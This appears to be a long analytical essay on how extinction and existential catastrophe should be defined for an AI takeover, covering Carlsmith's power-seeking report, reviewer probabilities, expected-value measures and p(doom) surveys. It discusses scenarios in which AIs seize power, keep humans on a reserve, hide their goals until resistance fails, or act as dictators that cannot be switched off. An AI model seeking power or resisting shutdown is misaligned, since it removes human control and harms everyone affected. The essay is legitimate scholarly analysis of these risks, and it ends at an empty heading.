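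If a successor is whatever takes our place, an AI in control of the planet qualifies. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill set a stricter condition in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), which defends the view that effects on the distant future matter most. They use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and also for any descendants, biological or not, whose moral status is at least comparable to ours. An AI that human engineers built and trained on human writing has some claim to be a descendant, even if it killed us, since a son who murders his parents is still their son. Whether it has comparable moral status depends on facts about its mind that nobody yet knows how to check, so under this definition an observer could not tell whether humanity went extinct when the last *Homo sapiens* died.

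Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, worries about what happens when people use different definitions without noticing. For example, a minister and the founder of an AI company might both sign a pledge to prevent human extinction. The minister wants people to continue to exist. The founder expects digital minds to replace people within a century and sees this as humanity growing up, so the founder wants the outcome that the minister signed the pledge to prevent. Torres reports that the idea of a digital rather than biological future for humanity is widespread in the technology sector, and that some people there want artificial beings to replace our species soon.

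Torres concludes that "I oppose human extinction" is meaningless until the speaker says more. That is too strong for ordinary conversation, where, as Torres acknowledges, most people use "extinction" to mean that our species disappears entirely and forever. But it is a fair warning about the academic literature. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, likewise finds that philosophers use the word in many ways, without clear agreement on its meaning. According to Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, Torres's survey of philosophers mostly assumes terminal extinction, in which the species disappears forever, whether or not something intelligent follows it. A philosopher who answered that terminal extinction would be bad could therefore still hold almost any view about a takeover.

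### MacAskill's classification

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill discusses AI takeover in the chapter on value lock-in rather than the one on extinction. He gives two reasons: a takeover might not kill everyone, and even if it did, AI agents would carry on civilisation, possibly for billions of years. A pandemic that killed everyone, by contrast, would end civilisation unless another species eventually rebuilt it. In its effect on the long-run future, a takeover is therefore more like a permanent conquest than an asteroid strike.

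The comparison with lock-in holds only if the AI's aims last. MacAskill also deliberately leaves the deaths out of his classification, because he is sorting disasters by their effect on the distant future. A takeover that kills everyone would be just as deadly as a pandemic that does, and it would make little difference to the people alive at the time that the takeover leaves a civilisation behind.

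Sienicki and Sienicki consider only whether *Homo sapiens* survives, and they assume that its extinction would end humanity's prospects. They accept that anyone who thinks successors could preserve those prospects would have to define what counts as continuity and then reclassify the outcomes, but they leave this to others.

### Hard cases

The definitions agree about an asteroid that sterilises the planet, but they differ on stranger outcomes. An AI with effectively all power might produce some of these, since it could scan brains, store embryos or keep captives indefinitely. Greenblatt's footnotes to his Redwood Research notes are the most detailed attempt to say which of these outcomes would count as extinction. The last column of the table shows whether anyone is left who values the sorts of things humans do.

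| What happens | Is *Homo sapiens* gone? | Extinction on Greenblatt's rules? | Is intelligent life from Earth gone? | Does anyone still value what humans do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone freely agrees to become an upload | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The AI uploads everyone by force | Yes | Only if no one would accept it on reflection | No | Yes, if the AI doesn't alter their minds |
| The AI kills everyone and makes new humans later | Yes, until it makes them | Yes, unless the new humans derive from people alive at the takeover | No | Yes, after a gap |
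| The AI keeps 40,000 people on the reserve | No | No, unless it has rewired them all | No | Yes, but they have no power |
| The AI kills everyone and breaks down a century later | Yes | Yes | Not until the AI breaks down | Only if the AI did, and only until it breaks down |

Greenblatt counts a forced upload as death unless the person would accept it on reflection, and people can object because of what happens to them afterwards. So if an AI scanned two people in the same way, then treated one copy well and the other badly, only one of them might have died by his rules. This is strange as a definition of death, since we don't normally decide whether someone survived by how their future goes. It makes more sense as a way of counting losses, because Greenblatt wants his total to include fates that people would consider about as bad as dying.

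Some of the world's eight billion people would very likely come to accept life as an upload, provided the AI treated them decently. Forcibly uploading everyone would then not count as extinction under his rules, even if it counted as billions of deaths.

It is also hard to tell what counts as consent. If the AI is boiling the oceans and offers uploading as the only shelter, nearly everyone will say yes, but the AI will have forced the choice on them. Greenblatt doesn't say in his footnotes whether this would be consent. His question about what people would accept on reflection is probably a better test, because it doesn't depend on what they agreed to in a panic.

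A defender of the species definition could reply that uploads aren't human, even if they were uploaded willingly. People have disagreed about similar questions since long before computers. Torres notes on Daily Nous that, in the standard Christian account, people who rise from the dead with new, glorified bodies are still fundamentally human.

An AI that killed everyone might create humans centuries later, perhaps because it had met aliens who wanted to see some. *Homo sapiens* would then not have gone terminally extinct in Torres's sense, which requires the species to stay gone. It would still have undergone what Torres calls demographic extinction, in which the population falls to zero, whether or not it later recovers.

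Greenblatt doesn't count later humans who are not really "downstream" of the people now alive, so humanity would still be extinct if an AI designed new humans from its general knowledge of the species. Frozen embryos are harder to classify. If the AI thawed them a hundred years after killing everyone else, the children would be the biological offspring of people who were alive at the takeover. They seem to be downstream in the ordinary sense, which would mean that humanity had survived as frozen embryos, though few of the people killed would have found much comfort in that.

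Suppose the AI keeps the surviving humans captive on a reserve and slowly lowers their birth rate, and the last one dies 350 years after the takeover. The AI has then caused human extinction, but Greenblatt's definition doesn't cover it because his cut-off is 300 years. Forecasters need some cut-off, because a forecast without one could never turn out false. But as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, avoiding extinction for a set period is not the same as avoiding it in the end.

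Under Bostrom's 2002 definitions, the reserve is a shriek, or a crunch if the AI is too limited to count as posthumanity, but not a bang. In his 2013 terms, it becomes a flawed realisation once the machines reach technological maturity, whether that happens before or after the last captive dies.

**An AI that dies out.** If the AI kills everyone and fails a century later, human extinction in the ordinary sense has already happened. For someone who cares about intelligent life from Earth, the disaster is the AI's failure, at least until another species evolves that can build a civilisation. Torres's concept of final extinction is hard to apply here because it doesn't specify how long a successor has to last. A machine civilisation that outlived us by a million years would surely count as a successor and one that outlived us by a few days surely wouldn't, but a century is less clear.

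**A voluntary end.** Greenblatt doesn't call it extinction if humans make an informed decision to stop existing when they could have continued, or to turn themselves into something very inhuman. Bostrom (2002) considers whether the choice was right, rather than whether it was informed. He would count everyone ceasing to have children or committing suicide together as an existential disaster if it were a mistake, but not if it really were better not to exist. Under the species definition, it is extinction whether or not the choice was informed or right, because no humans are left.

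This case would become practical if the AI could argue much better than any human. It could persuade the people on the reserve to have no more children, using only true statements and reasons that seemed sound. They might insist that they had made an informed choice, and nobody but the AI could tell whether they had.

### How much of this is about words?

To test whether a disagreement about extinction is merely verbal, we can stop using the word and see what people still disagree about. Suppose two people imagine the same outcome, in which eight billion people have died, no human will ever live again, and machines with their own goals will run the solar system for a very long time. If one calls this extinction, the other doesn't, and they disagree about nothing else, their dispute is only about the word.

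Counting the AI as part of "humanity" doesn't change the loss of control either. It would then be true after the takeover that humanity is firmly in charge of its own future, but the people behind the fence would be no freer.

Other disagreements would remain. Someone about to enter a brain scanner wants to know whether she will wake up as the upload or die while a copy wakes up, and it wouldn't help her to learn that Greenblatt's rules count her as alive. Whether an AI has experiences is also a real question, though nobody can answer it at present. And two people could agree on every fact about the machines and still disagree about whether it matters that *Homo sapiens* in particular survives, or only that someone is there to enjoy the future. The minister and the founder would still have this disagreement about values if they rewrote their pledge without the word "extinction".

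## Does a lasting takeover count as an existential catastrophe?

A lasting takeover might destroy most of the future's potential value even if humans survive. It might also kill everyone but leave behind a civilisation that does rather well. Whether it is an existential catastrophe therefore depends on how the future under the AI compares with the future people would otherwise have had, which is harder to judge than whether humans survive.

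Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, bases its argument on six premises. The first five are predictions: by 2070, people will be able to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works and beat the best humans at important tasks; there will be strong incentives to build them; safe ones will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use; some will seek power in ways nobody intended and do more than a trillion dollars of damage; and this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. The sixth premise is that such a loss would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave it a 95% chance of being true if the other five are, but admitted that he hadn't thought about it very much.

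He loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically lowers the value of the paths civilisation could realistically take, and he invites readers to substitute their own definition.

### Carlsmith's reasons and doubts

The obvious way to reject the sixth premise is to expect the AIs to make a good future. Carlsmith rejects one reason some people have for expecting this, which is that any sufficiently intelligent mind will work out what is right and then want to do it. Suppose engineers build an AI to play suicide chess, a variant in which players try to lose. Making the AI smarter will make it better at losing, but won't lead it to conclude that it ought to win, or relieve poverty, even once it understands perfectly what people mean by "good".

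He takes more seriously the idea that intelligent agents have strategic reasons to cooperate, but he doubts that those reasons would help much after a takeover. An agent's reasons to be nice depend partly on how much power others have, and an AI that had just disempowered humanity would have little to fear from it. Intelligent, strategic humans have committed plenty of atrocities. He leaves open some other grounds for hope: the AIs might be conscious and happy, might get what they want, or might share some human values.

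The premise covers only disempowerment that nobody intended. Carlsmith thinks that sharing power with AIs, especially conscious and cooperative ones, may eventually be the right thing to do, and he denies that humans have some deep right to rule the systems they build. He wants people to understand what they are choosing before they choose it. This is a good reason to avoid a takeover, but it doesn't quite establish the premise, because a future that people never chose could still be about as good as one they would have chosen. The argument also needs the claim that people, given time, would choose much better than the AI does.

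### What reviewers made of the premise

Open Philanthropy asked outside experts to review a draft and give their own probabilities. Among the named reviewers, Aschenbrenner (2021) gave the sixth premise the lowest probability, 50%, in *Alignment report reviewer questions*. Ben Garfinkel, who had criticized older arguments for AI risk, gave it 75% in his own *Alignment report reviewer questions*. The philosophers Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney and David Thorstad also gave figures, as did the forecaster Eli Lifland, the AI researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Neel Nanda, and an anonymous software engineer. Later, 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, reviewed the finished report.

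| Reviewer | Chance of permanent disempowerment, given the four earlier premises | Chance that this would be an existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 40% | 95% |
| Aschenbrenner | 20% | 50% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 70% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 75% |
| Tarsney | 50% | 80% |
| Levinstein | 50% | 90% |
| Lifland | 80% | 95% |
| Kokotajlo | 95% | 98% |
| Nanda | 64% | 98% |
| Thorstad | 0.5% | 98% |
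| Superforecasters, combined | 5% | 40% |

The median estimate among the nine individual reviewers in the table is 90%. The table leaves out Soares, who merged the premise with others, and the philosopher David Wallace, who gave no figure. It also leaves out an anonymous computer scientist who put the chance far below 0.1% but may have misunderstood the question.

Thorstad thinks permanent disempowerment is extremely unlikely, but he is as sure as Kokotajlo that it would be a catastrophe. So someone can think AI risk is low without being optimistic about what AIs would do with power.

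The premise still has a large effect on the total. Carlsmith's first five probabilities multiply to 5.4%. Including his 95% for this premise gives 5.1%, while Aschenbrenner's 50% would give 2.7% and the superforecasters' 40% would give 2.2%. Two people who agree about everything AIs will do could therefore report risks that differ by more than a factor of two. Carlsmith has said he is disinclined to defer to the superforecasters on this premise because it is largely a question of ethics. Their track records are in predicting events, and no event will settle this question.

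### Would the AIs that win be the ones we mind least?

Aschenbrenner bases his 50% partly on which AIs would be able to take over. He argues that if a system had terrible goals, people would fight it and probably win, as they did against the Nazis. So if an AI takes over, it is more likely to be one whose goals are only slightly off. His example is an AI that understands GDP and maximises it without falsifying the statistics, but neglects things that GDP measures badly, such as opera. He thinks present-day society does something similar and that the AI might do better, for instance by settling space. In his view, living under it would be more like seeing your least favourite party win an election than like being conquered.

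In his comments on the review, Carlsmith replies that in most cases where the first five premises hold, people would badly want to stop the takeover but be unable to. He also doubts that a slightly wrong goal leads to only a slightly worse future. GDP and human welfare tend to rise together now, but they probably wouldn't if an AI pushed GDP as high as physically possible. He expects the AI's goals to be unrelated to what people care about, like getting as many clicks as possible on a website, rather than evil.

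Aschenbrenner is right that the AIs able to take over would not be a random sample of possible AIs. But his argument is weaker if an AI could hide its goals until resistance was useless, or could act faster than governments could respond. His best cases also may not be takeovers. If people roughly knew the GDP maximiser's goals and were relaxed about letting it run things, it did not seize power against their wishes. Aschenbrenner says his objection is mostly to how Carlsmith frames disempowerment.

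Aschenbrenner also argues that the AI might have better values than ours. Evolution is a crude process not aimed at morality, yet it produced creatures with a sophisticated morality, so training might do the same. Because he can't tell whether the AI's values would be better or worse than ours, he halves the probability of catastrophe. Carlsmith questions whether training a system to maximise clicks would give it anything like human morality. If its main goal were still clicks, he asks, would Aschenbrenner be unsure whether its values or his own were more worth pursuing? Carlsmith suspects that anyone unsure about this has given up on morality altogether.

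### Could losing power by accident be better than keeping it?

Garfinkel compares the takeover with what humans would otherwise do, which he isn't sure would be good. People might enslave AIs, create AIs that suffer, or allow far fewer AIs to exist than would be best. They might also be too attached to power ever to give it up, even when they should. An accidental loss of control could then be the only way to a better future. Tarsney made the related point that in some disempowerment scenarios, humans should have handed over power but didn't. This is a serious challenge to the idea that people given time would choose well, because more time won't help if they are bad at giving up power.

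Garfinkel also thinks competition might shape future minds in much the same way whether or not humans stay in charge. If some kinds of AI outcompete all others, they may end up in control either way. The takeover would then make less difference in the long run, because a future that began under human control would have ended up similar.

He also imagines an AI that acts like a benevolent dictator. It looks after people well and shares most of their values, but it won't let anyone switch it off. If human values are likely to get worse over the centuries, people today might prefer this. Carlsmith replies that if humans can still direct large amounts of resources as they like, they haven't been disempowered in the sense he means.

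Carlsmith gives a similar answer about the world described in *The Age of Em*, by the economist Robin Hanson, where uploads called "ems" do nearly all the work. If the ems hold the power, he is inclined to say that humans still hold it. If ems aren't human, he thinks it matters how much power people intended to hand over. He admits that it is a borderline case if a long series of trades, each good for both sides, leads to a result most people wouldn't want on reflection.

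These answers make the sixth premise more likely to be true by excluding mild cases from the definition of disempowerment. Under the narrower definition, disempowerment is more likely to be a catastrophe but less likely to happen, so anyone who raises the first probability for this reason should also lower the second.

### Three ways to measure the loss

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith quotes a footnote in which Ord deliberately declines to make "potential" precise. Ord mentions two ways to define it more precisely. It could be the value of the best future still open to us, or the expected value of the future if we followed the best possible policy from now on.

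The expected value of the future is the average value of all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Ord and the philosopher Owen Cotton-Barratt had earlier defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Their definition doesn't assume that anyone follows the best policy. They called the opposite, an event after which the future is worth much more in expectation, an "existential eucatastrophe".

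An example with made-up numbers shows how far these measures can differ. Suppose the best future humans could reach is worth 100 and an empty universe is worth 0. Before the takeover, there is a 30% chance of the best future, a 50% chance of a disappointing one worth 10, and a 20% chance of one worth 0. The expected value is 30% × 100 + 50% × 10, or 35. Suppose also that the expected value would be 80 if everyone acted as wisely as possible and only bad luck could spoil the outcome.

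An AI then takes over and makes its own values permanent. The future is now certain to be worth 30, so its best possible value and its expected value are both 30.

| What is measured | Before | After | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the best reachable future | 100 | 30 | 70% |
| Expected value under the best policy | 80 | 30 | 62.5% |
| Expected value as things stand | 35 | 30 | about 14% |

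If an existential catastrophe means losing more than half, the takeover is one by the first two measures but not by the third. People can agree on what the AI did and how good its civilisation is, yet disagree about how much was lost. The takeover is a disaster to those who care about how well humanity could have done, but a modest loss to those who care about how well it was likely to do, because 70% of the time people would have ended up with a worse future than the AI's.

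With the same starting numbers, the two measures that ignore policy give different answers when the AI's future is worth between 17.5 and 50. If it were worth 40, the takeover would destroy 60% of the value of the best reachable future but raise the expected value by about 14%.

The best possible future and the expected value can also disagree the other way round. Suppose the AI could hand everything back to humanity, restoring the prospects people had before the takeover, but there is only a 1% chance that it ever will. Otherwise, its civilisation is worth 1. The best future is still open, so nothing is lost by the first measure, but the expected value has fallen from 35 to 1% × 35 + 99% × 1, or about 1.3. Carlsmith points out that very good futures are "open" to a future AI or totalitarian regime only in the way that jumping out of a window is open to him: he could do it, but he won't.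 A useful measure of potential must therefore partly reflect how likely each future is, which is why he writes about paths that civilisation could *realistically* take.

Measuring potential by the best policy avoids some of this trouble, but, like Ord's account of lock-in, it depends on whose choices count. If the AI's choices count, the best policy is for it to open the fence, so very little potential has been lost. Ord says that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents we create. If the AI is one of them, his measure could count its choices as ours.

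### Whose probabilities?

The expected-value measure depends on what would have happened without the takeover. If the human future would have had little value anyway, little is lost when an AI's future replaces it, so anyone using this measure has to estimate the value of both futures.

The estimate should also include the chance of a takeover, but this has the odd result that the same takeover counts as a smaller loss the more people expected it. Suppose a future without a takeover would be worth 80 and one with it worth 5. If a takeover had a 10% chance, the expected value beforehand was 72.5, and the takeover destroys 93% of it. If it was already 95% likely, the expected value was 8.75, and the takeover destroys only 43%. In the second case, it is probably better to say that the existential catastrophe happened earlier, when a takeover became almost certain.

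Another problem is that if expected value depends on what people believe, bad news can lower it. Carlsmith gives the example of learning that the universe is much smaller than we thought. That would reduce how good we expect the future to be, but people wouldn't normally call it an existential catastrophe. He suggests fixing a standard for the estimate, such as what someone would believe after thinking about it for six months. This helps with hasty opinions, but new evidence could still lower a careful person's estimate.

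In the survey mentioned earlier, Greaves also asks which probabilities an expected-value definition should use. She separates this from whether to judge an event by the prospects it leaves or by how history turns out. Suppose an AI seems certain to rule forever but fails after two hundred years because of a flaw nobody could have known about, and the survivors then build a splendid civilisation. The takeover was an existential catastrophe if we judge it by the prospects it left when it happened, but not if we judge it by the outcome. Historians might prefer to judge by the outcome, but people deciding what to prevent can only judge by prospects.

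### Extinction with good successors

On an expected-value definition, even human extinction isn't necessarily an existential catastrophe. If the AI kills everyone and its civilisation then goes as well as ours would have, the value of the future hasn't fallen. One utilitarian has argued that this is likely. Humans, the most powerful species on Earth, have wiped out many others without obviously damaging the long-run future. He suggests that if AI becomes the most powerful species, our extinction might pose almost no existential risk. He expects advanced AIs to be more altruistic than people, and says they could end humanity gently by persuading everyone to have fewer children.

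The comparison with other species relies on the idea that greater power usually comes with a greater ability to improve the world. But a click maximiser would have that ability without any inclination to use it. Humans also use their own values when they judge whether wiping out other species made the future worse. A great ape judging by its own values might reach a different answer, and after a takeover humans would be in the apes' position.

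A defender of the expected-value definition can accept the odd conclusion. "Existential catastrophe" then means damage to the whole future, and killing eight billion people is a monstrous crime whether or not the term applies.

Another reply is that the definition doesn't require the value being averaged to be utilitarian. Someone who thinks it matters that humans in particular survive, or that nobody should gain a future by mass murder, can give the AI's future a lower value for those reasons. In the earlier example, they would need to lower it from 30 to below 17.5 for the takeover to destroy half the expected value. Whether human survival and justice should count for that much against the lives of an entire civilisation is an ethical question that changing the definition won't answer.

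Defining existential catastrophe by the value of the best reachable future doesn't avoid the objection either. If the AI's civilisation can achieve a future worth 100, the best reachable future is still worth 100 after the last human dies. Any definition based only on how good the future is allows successors to make up for human extinction, unless humanity's survival is part of what makes a future good.

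### Does the takeover have to be permanent?

Sienicki and Sienicki don't count even a civilisation-scale disaster as existential if people survive, society can recover, and humans keep or could regain real influence. The recovered society needn't rebuild its earlier institutions or technology. A takeover that lasts thirty years, a short time compared with how long civilisation might last, isn't an existential catastrophe if the AI then breaks down and the survivors rebuild, even if millions or billions of people died.

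Nobody living under the AI would know whether its rule was permanent. Under the best-future measure, even a small chance of reversal could change the verdict, because any real chance keeps the best future possible. Under expected value, the loss shrinks gradually as the chance of reversal rises. Suppose the AI's civilisation is worth 2, and that humans would have a future with an expected value of 35 if they regained control. With a 10% chance of regaining it, the expected value after the takeover is 5.3, a loss of 85%. With a 60% chance, it is 21.8, a loss of 38%. Under the half-value threshold, the takeover in this example stops being an existential catastrophe once the chance of reversal passes about 47%.

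Any threshold is hard to apply to a slow takeover. An AI might seize the armies but still depend on human workers, and become impossible to remove only after building robots to replace them. Suppose the seizure lowers the expected value from 35 to 19, and the robots then lower it from 19 to 10. Each step destroys a little under half of the remaining value, so neither is an existential catastrophe by itself, but together they destroy 71% of the original value. It makes sense to judge the whole process, but then someone has to decide where it starts and ends. Garfinkel raises a practical version of this problem when he asks whether disempowerment might happen one small loss at a time. Carlsmith thinks it could, though he is more hopeful that people would notice and stop it if it happened slowly.

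Even if humans never regain power, the value of the future is still undetermined while the AI's aims can change. Its successors might come to care about things that make a future good, or stop caring about the few good things it valued. Losing control determines how much value is lost only if the AI's aims are locked in, or if every way they might change is about equally bad.

Carlsmith's fifth premise already includes the word "permanently", so anyone who doubts that an AI could keep control forever should lower their probability for that premise but not for the sixth. Lowering both would count the same doubt twice.

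### Are most futures either nearly perfect or nearly worthless?

These disagreements about definitions would matter much less if futures worth 30 hardly ever happened. Suppose every possible future were worth either about 100 or about 0. Under every definition, a takeover would then be an existential catastrophe if it fixed the future near 0 and people had previously had a fair chance of reaching 100, but not if it fixed the future near 100.

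Bostrom's advice to maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe, makes most sense if futures divide roughly this way. Critics of that advice call this division Dichotomy. They set out three arguments for it but ultimately reject it.

Some argue that any civilisation competent enough to survive will gradually reach a near-best future. Critics reply that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or could avoid hearing arguments about it at all. The argument also gives little support to fears about takeover, because if competence were enough for a civilisation to reach such a future, an AI's civilisation should reach it too.

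Another possibility is that value has a low upper limit, so that any large and decent civilisation comes close to the maximum. An AI's civilisation might then also come close, unless nothing in it had any value. The critics add that there is probably no limit to how bad a future can be, even if value has an upper limit. Some futures could therefore be far worse than empty ones, and a division into near-best and near-worthless leaves these out.

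The argument most unfavourable to AIs is that the best use of matter and energy might be enormously better than almost any other, so an AI that didn't aim for it would produce almost nothing by comparison. But most human futures would also miss it. Suppose humanity had a 5% chance of a future worth 100 and otherwise got a future worth 1. The expected value would be about 6. A takeover that guaranteed a future worth 1 would destroy 83% of that expected value, even though there was a 95% chance that the future would have been worth 1 anyway.

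There is little evidence for or against this last argument. In one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But studies of perception suggest that felt intensity rises much more slowly than the stimulus that causes it. Both findings are weak evidence about the best way to use a galaxy's resources.

The critics think the deepest problem for Dichotomy may be how unsure we should be about whether civilisations converge, whether value has a ceiling, and whether the best use of resources is vastly better than the rest. Some answers to these questions divide futures sharply and others don't, so anyone who gives weight to both kinds of answer should expect a fair chance of a future in the middle.

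The critics also expect different groups to control different parts of space. If a star system is easier to defend than to attack, each group could keep its share and use it as it liked, so the total value would depend on how much went to groups with good aims. A takeover would leave humans without a share, but several AIs might divide the stars. If one in ten of them used its share as well as possible and the rest produced nothing of value, the future would be worth about 10, and other divisions could give any number in between.

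One reader replied that with a great many groups, good and bad shares would average out, and most futures would be worth about the same whatever anyone did. Another defended a weaker version of Dichotomy, in which *most* lock-ins that push civilisation away from the best outcomes leave it with less than a tenth of the value it could have had. If lasting takeovers are like most lock-ins, nearly all of them would count as existential catastrophes by the best-future measure, and the future worth 30 would be a rare exception.

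A third reader thought that the future's value depends nearly entirely on whether civilisation works out carefully what to do with its resources before using them. Getting even a few moral questions wrong might leave the future worth almost nothing, so the value achieved would be roughly the share of resources used as that deliberation recommends. A misaligned AI would have no obvious reason to deliberate this way, but a human government might not do so either. If it didn't, a takeover would lose much less than the best-future measure suggests.

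## What do published estimates of AI doom count?

People who discuss AI risk in public often combine all of these outcomes into one number, called p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, from September 2026, describes it as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe or "doomsday scenario". Some people use "doom" to mean literal human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Axios lists several estimates together: 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 10% to 20% from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Amodei's figure is for a "catastrophic outcome", and the article doesn't say what the other three figures cover.

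Many of the figures published in 2026 are at or near 10%, but most of these are estimates of different things, so their similarity doesn't mean they confirm one another.

### Christiano's separate figures

In 2023, Christiano published separate estimates for several outcomes because people had misunderstood some numbers he gave on a podcast. By "powerful AI" he meant AI able to make human labour obsolete.

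| Outcome | Chance | How it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by systems that humans build, 7% by later systems that AIs build |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% extinction without a takeover, 15% other ways, such as a permanent dystopia |

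A journalist could fairly report Christiano's p(doom) as 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%. None of these is quite an estimate of human extinction. By "most humans" he meant more than half, so the 20% includes disasters with billions of survivors. However, he treated the 9% as a chance of extinction when he added up the last row, and later admitted this was imprecise.

The last row also includes the whole 22% for takeover. Christiano thought that life under an AI might not be objectively terrible, but he still counted every takeover as irreversibly spoiling the future. That is slightly stronger than Carlsmith's 95% for a similar premise. It also means that Christiano's takeover figure excludes cases in which the AI fails and the survivors rebuild. The 11% covers cases in which everyone dies, and also cases in which the AI kills nearly everyone but leaves a reserve for 40,000 people.

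He warned readers not to take the numbers too seriously, since he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% the next. Only the 15% estimate had much to do with his job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that.

A commenter on these figures compared them with those of Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Buterin put his p(doom) at about 12% and his chance of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more, so extinction by 2050 made up at least three quarters of his p(doom). The commenter's own figures were 60% for doom and 10% for extinction by 2050. Their estimates of extinction by 2050 are therefore close, but their p(doom)s differ by a factor of five.

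### What the surveys asked

The most quoted survey comes from the research group AI Impacts, which polled AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its methods *FAQ*. The 2023 edition, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. One question asked how likely they thought it was that AI progress would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them answered, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

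AI Impacts published the newest edition of the survey in September 2026, but researchers answered it in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article about the results, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the same question. The analysis covers 1,580 respondents from nearly 20,000 invitations, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. The median doubled from 5% to 10% in a year, while the mean rose by only about two percentage points. The doubling may exaggerate the change in opinion, because if most people answer in round numbers, a fairly small shift can move the median that far.

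Under this wording, a respondent should count three of the four outcomes in the grid: the reserve, machines alone and the empty Earth. The recovery doesn't count, because the disempowerment isn't permanent. Some disasters outside the grid also count, such as terrorists using an obedient AI to design a virus that kills everyone. Two researchers could therefore both answer 10% even if one is thinking of extinction by terrorism and the other of a peaceful reserve.

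The phrase "similarly permanent and severe" is also open to interpretation. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting on existential risk gave a median probability of 25% to "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100", and some explained how they had interpreted the question. One wouldn't count a future without present-day humans as disempowerment if considered human preferences still had a major influence on it. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. The question also didn't mention AI, so a nuclear war that killed everyone would count.

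Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that the AI Impacts framing isn't neutral. The 2023 edition asked the question in several ways, which gives some idea of how much the framing matters. According to IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the version, gave extinction or severe disempowerment more than a 10% chance. When the survey asked how good or bad human-level AI would be for people, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes, with extinction as the example. So wording made a difference, but researchers differed far more from each other. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that in the December 2024 answers, the 25th percentile was 1% and the 75th was 25%.

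The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has asked about narrower outcomes. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the result of the institute's 2022 tournament as about a 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century. That covers futures in which only machines remain and those in which Earth is left empty, but none with human survivors. The tournament's experts and forecasters disagreed widely. Excluding a few answers of zero, the middle 90% of their estimates ran from about one in a million to 37%.

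Between May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's later panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), answered a question about mass death from AI. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines the catastrophe as an AI-related disaster that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert puts the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

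This definition doesn't match the grid's categories. An AI that took over without killing anyone and ruled forever wouldn't count, and neither would one that let humanity die out over several centuries by lowering the birth rate. A disaster that killed a billion people would count even if human governments stayed in charge. Some LEAP forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before one this large happened, so a low estimate doesn't mean they expected AI to be harmless.

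Two newer results use the word "catastrophe" more broadly still. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over several rounds. They judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030, but the study counted more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, and more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe this century. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, which reports the poll, doesn't define "catastrophe".

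| Question | Deadline | Answer | Which outcomes in the grid count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024: extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Median 10% | The reserve, machines alone, the empty Earth |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022: human extinction from AI | This century | About 3% | Machines alone, the empty Earth |
| LEAP, May to June 2026: over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | Median 2% with slow AI progress, 10% with rapid | Any of the four, if enough people die fast enough |
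| Expert study, late 2025: for example, a million deaths or $100 billion lost | 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks | Any of the four, but also many events far short of a takeover |
| Cybernews, October 2026: a catastrophe caused by AI | This century | Over 40% of respondents say at least 10% | Unclear |

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 AI models from 33 developers. The title calls the outcome "existential risk", although the question was about extinction or similar disempowerment. The paper compares the models' answers with those of researchers surveyed in 2023, whose median was 5%. The models' 10% equals the researchers' median from December 2024, but the match isn't much of an independent check, because the models learn from text that discusses the same surveys.

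### Deadlines and conditions

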